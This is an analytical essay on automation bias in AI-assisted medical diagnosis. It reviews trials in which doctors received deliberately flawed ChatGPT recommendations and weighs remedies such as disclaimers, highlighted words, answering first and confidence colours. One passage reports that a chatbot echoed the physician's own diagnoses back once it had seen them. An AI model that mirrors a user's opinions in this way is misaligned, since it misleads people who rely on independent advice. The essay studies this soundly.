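In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 75 minutes each to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations available to half of the doctors and left the other half's unmodified.

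*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the flawed cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) instead and cited an electrical test of her muscles that the doctors had never received. According to the trial's record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors should be subtle, but trained doctors should be able to identify them. Doctors could have caught this one from the antibodies, or by noticing that the test was not in the notes.

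In Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), three physicians scored the doctors' answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final diagnosis and the next steps they proposed.

| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of the six | Simple difference | Reported difference |
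|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The reported differences are larger than the gaps between the published averages because the researchers adjusted them statistically. The 14.0-point difference is an estimate from a statistical model, while the published averages differ by 11.6 points. Random assignment of only 44 people can easily put more of the stronger doctors in one group. If the doctors with flawed advice had backgrounds that predicted a score 2.4 points higher, the 11.6-point gap would understate the effect by that much, and adjusting for it would give 14.0 points. Differences between the cases are a less likely reason, since both groups worked on the same six. Both figures support the same conclusion, because 11.6 is well within the reported 95% confidence interval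 of 8.3 to 19.7 points.

Both averages cover all six cases, but the advice differed on only three. If the groups did equally well on the cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was twice the overall gap. On those three, doctors with flawed advice would have scored about 62% for their final diagnoses, 29 points below doctors with sound advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If 70% also read each flawed recommendation, and the errors affected no one else, reading one lowered the score by about 41 points.

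However, the groups may not have done equally well on the sound cases. A doctor who spotted an invented test in one case might have ignored good advice in the next, which would be disuse. The overall gap would then combine the effects of misuse and disuse, and telling them apart would require separate scores for sound and flawed cases.

The trial also had no group without AI, so the gap includes the benefit of sound advice as well as any harm from flawed advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 62% on the three altered cases, the flawed advice did no harm on average, and the whole 29-point gap came from the benefit of sound advice. If they would have scored 85%, the flawed advice lowered scores by 23 points and sound advice raised them by less than six.

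The same figures give a rough estimate of how accurate the chatbot must be for doctors to benefit from it. If doctors score 90.5% with sound advice and 62% with flawed advice, those who would score 75% alone benefit as long as at least 46% of the recommendations are sound. Those who would score 85% alone need about 81% to be sound. This assumes that doctors respond to each recommendation the same way however often the chatbot errs.

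Wrong AI advice can make experts less accurate than they would be with no advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to evaluate cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked alone. Highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that the AI had used recovered little of the lost accuracy.

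### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that Qazi and colleagues observed the ordinary effect of wrong information, not automation bias. People make worse decisions when a source they have reason to trust gives them false information. A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because a laboratory mixed up two blood samples has not shown a bias towards laboratories. On this view, the trial confirms that doctors use the information they receive, but does not show that they treat machines differently from other sources.

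The trial cannot test this objection, because every recommendation carried the same label. To test it, researchers could show doctors the same recommendations, some right and some wrong, and attribute each at random to a chatbot, a colleague or a textbook. If wrong recommendations lowered accuracy equally under every label, the objection would be right that doctors were not deferring to machines in particular. If they lowered it more under the chatbot's label, doctors would be giving the chatbot extra weight. That would be a mistake only if the chatbot was no more accurate than the other sources, so the researchers would also have to tell doctors that the sources were equally accurate, or let them find out.

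Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, use a simple version of this design. They gave 372 Danish primary care doctors a diagnostic signal for urinary tract infections, randomly labelled as either an AI prediction or the result of a common dipstick test. The signal was equally accurate under both labels. The doctors made decisions before and after seeing it, so the researchers could measure how much it changed their decisions under each label.

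If advice had the same effect on doctors whether it was labelled as coming from a colleague or a chatbot, that would not prove they were equally justified in following both. A colleague who cites an electrical test might have seen a result that is missing from the notes, but a chatbot given only the notes has no access to such a result. The same invented test should therefore raise more suspicion when it comes from the chatbot.

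Relabelling tests only one meaning of automation bias. The term also covers using advice in place of one's own search for evidence, which people might do with a colleague's opinion too. To detect this, researchers would need to compare which parts of the notes doctors read when they have advice and when they don't.

The limited evidence on labels mostly supports the objection. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy under either label. Radiologists as a group rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but its errors still lowered their accuracy. As with simpler aids, what they said about the advice was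 a poor guide to how they used it.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study of internal medicine faculty that found a similar result for longer consultation advice. Physicians adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they thought an AI or a human specialist had written them. This is good evidence against a general preference for either source, but it does not show whether physicians were equally good at spotting errors from both.

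Wrong AI advice can harm decisions even without fluent prose. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI. When the category was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. None of the studies the review identified had directly tested whether a language model's fluency makes automation bias more likely.

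The objection changes what the Pakistani trial can show about doctors' psychology, but a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if a colleague's letter would have caused the same mistake. Relying on the advice is misuse if the doctor would have done better not to, whether or not doctors are especially deferential to machines. Testing for this requires a comparison with doctors working alone, which the trial lacks. Rodman and Zwaan also favour that comparison in an article summarised in *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*.

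The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. Reminding doctors that chatbots make mistakes might be enough if they had an irrational faith in machines, but if they respond to wrong advice from a chatbot much as they would to a colleague's, reminders could make them ignore a useful source. Some may already do so. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. A good remedy therefore has to help people tell sound advice from flawed advice.

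### Warnings, highlighted words and missing answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies with this aim. Its 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

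One group saw the advice as the model wrote it. A second saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw advice with red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group received reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out which option it supported or do the last step of the calculation themselves.

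The table shows results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last column is d′, a measure of how well participants could tell right advice from wrong, calculated from the published rates.

| Advice | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 56% | 34% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.70 |
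| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Without the final answer | 37% | 42% | 0.53 |

All three remedies reduced misuse, but two seem to have increased disuse. Highlighting prevented 18 mistakes per 100 pieces of wrong advice and caused 14 per 100 pieces of right advice. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, highlighting helps only when less than about 56% of the disputed advice is right. Leaving out the final answer helps only when less than about 70% is right. If accepting wrong advice is five times as bad as rejecting right advice, these limits rise to about 87% and 92%. The limits are rough because the increases in disuse were not statistically significant.

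The disclaimer improved both figures, which is surprising because it was identical on good and bad advice and so gave participants no information about which to doubt. It could have helped only by making them examine the argument more closely. The researchers had asked them not to use other sources, but logic questions suit this kind of examination because everything needed to answer them is on the page.

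The improvement may not have been real. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the rate of accepting helpful advice divided by the rate of accepting harmful advice. They compared each remedy with unmodified advice once for the logic questions and three times for the jars, using different definitions of reliance. Only one of these 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement (p = 0.04), and they did not correct for the number of tests. A similar prompt, the word "Verify", had not helped Skitka's students. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

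The ratio of the acceptance rate for right advice to the rate for wrong advice can also rise when people become more cautious. Someone who accepts 66% of right advice and 56% of wrong advice has a ratio of about 1.2. If that person keeps the same d′ but accepts only 20% of right advice, they will accept about 13.5% of wrong advice, and the ratio will rise to about 1.5. A researcher who looked only at the ratio would report more appropriate reliance, even though the person had become no better at telling right advice from wrong.

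In the jar task, removing the final answer from the advice clearly reduced misuse but increased disuse. When any movement towards the advice counted as reliance, people who saw the full advice followed it in 91% of cases where it would have improved their estimate and 85% of cases where it would not. Without the final number, these figures fell to 67% and 57%. People's ability to tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice, measured by d′, was almost unchanged at about 0.3. Many participants may have decided that working out the final number was not worth the effort, whatever the quality of the advice.

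None of the remedies significantly changed the accuracy of participants' final answers on either task. On the logic questions, participants got 36% right alone and 46% right after seeing the advice. They could have reached 62% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the advice. Some apparent misuse did not lower accuracy, because many people who accepted a wrong answer had started with a different wrong one. Bo and colleagues still counted this as over-reliance, arguing that people learn more from working on a problem themselves.

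Participants' confidence also did little to help them notice their mistakes. On the logic questions, it rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Removing the final answer is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. Other versions make people wait for the advice or give their own answer first. All of Bo and colleagues' participants answered first, yet those who saw unmodified advice still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Answering first therefore does not prevent misuse, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it cannot show how much answering first reduced misuse.

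Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The effect on physicians was especially strong when the AI also explained its recommendation. Less deference is an improvement only if the advice people stop following is mostly wrong.

Bihorac describes two trials in which physicians were no more accurate overall when they gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues (2026) had 70 American physicians work through written cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schlicker and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians listen to recorded heart sounds with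 help from an AI that became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. Answering first could still have helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right, since the results are averages, but these trials do not support it as a general remedy.

Everett and colleagues' trial also suggests why going first can fail with a chatbot. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen the physician's list, and 3% of the time when it had not. A physician who shares their opinion with the chatbot may get it back. Keeping the first answer from the chatbot would avoid this. Bihorac suggests that hospitals test diagnostic tools by having the physician and the AI each record an impression before either sees the other's.

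Cognitive forcing may be more useful for teaching. Fan and colleagues (2026), also cited by Bihorac, compared an AI that gave medical students answers with one that only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week later, the students tried to diagnose a difficult case without the tools. Of those who had begun with the questions, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The test was a single case, and the analysis left out more than a fifth of the students who entered the trial. Even if the result holds, it concerns what students can later do alone, not how well they use advice when they have it.

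### Correcting trust or showing the evidence

If people trust an aid too much or too little, an obvious remedy is to tell them so. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this with people who managed uninhabited vehicle missions and had to agree or disagree with automated advice. Some participants received feedback on their trust calibration, the match between their trust and the aid's accuracy. When their trust was inappropriate, they saw a message asking them to take their time and check the display carefully. Every participant used two versions of the display, one of which was more transparent about the automation.

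Greater transparency made people better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and led to faster decisions, lower perceived workload and higher trust. The feedback did not make people better at judging which advice to accept, even with the more transparent display.

This feedback gives people less to learn from than ground-truth feedback. If people learn that the aid was wrong about a particular route, they can look for what that case has in common with other failures. Those told only that they trust the aid too much can respond by accepting less of all its advice, including the correct advice, which replaces misuse with disuse. The message in this experiment also included an instruction to examine the evidence, but this would not have helped people who were already doing so or did not know what to look for.

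Remedies for chatbots differ in the same way. The links to sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment and the highlighted routes in the large mazes helped because they gave people evidence about the particular answer. Reminders that a chatbot can be wrong, and obstacles to accepting its advice, apply equally to all its answers. They can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if people respond by checking and can recognise an error.

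Bo and colleagues highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The highlighting differed from answer to answer, but it was not necessarily evidence about whether an answer was right. A word can be improbable because several synonyms would have fit equally well, and a claim can be false even when every word in it was probable.

### Accuracy figures and coloured warnings for doctors

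Qazi and colleagues designed a second trial around information that varies from case to case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial's record from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them flawed. One group of doctors sees the recommendations in plain text. The other also sees ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a colour based on how confident a panel of AI models, including GPT-5.1 itself, is in the recommendation. The researchers call these two cues a behavioural nudge.

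Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour. Red means the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets, orange means it is above that accuracy but below 100%, and green means it is 100%. Using three models should reduce the effect of any one model's stated confidence not matching its accuracy, but it will help less when the models make the same mistake.

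The two cues should have different effects. A single accuracy figure can correct a doctor's general level of trust, but it can't show which recommendations to doubt because it is the same for every case. Half the recommendations in this trial are wrong, so if the figure were 90%, a doctor who believed it would trust them far too much. The colours can help doctors tell flawed recommendations from sound ones, provided that red appears more often on the flawed ones. Because doctors see both cues together, the trial cannot measure their separate effects.

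Doctors also have to interpret the colours correctly. Suppose the dataset accuracy is 90% and the models' average confidence in a recommendation is 85%. The recommendation is marked red, but if that confidence is calibrated, it is still 85% likely to be right. Red is a good reason to check the notes, but doctors who take it to mean the advice is wrong will reject a lot of good advice.

A red mark would also be less informative in a clinic than in the trial. Suppose red appears on 80% of flawed recommendations and 10% of sound ones. When half of the recommendations are flawed, 89% of the red ones are flawed. When only one in ten is flawed, the share falls to 47%, just as a good alarm has a low positive predictive value when events are rare. The models may also recognise errors planted by the researchers more easily than their own. A model may well be confident in its own mistake, and the other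 two may agree with it.

For these reasons, a better average score across the six cases would not be enough to recommend the cues. Suppose they raised doctors' scores by 20 points when the chatbot's recommendation was flawed and lowered them by 10 when it was sound. Half of the recommendations in the trial are flawed, so doctors would gain five points on average. In a clinic where one recommendation in ten was flawed, the same cues would lower the average by seven points. They would help only if more than a third of the recommendations were flawed, and few hospitals would want to use a chatbot that was wrong so often.
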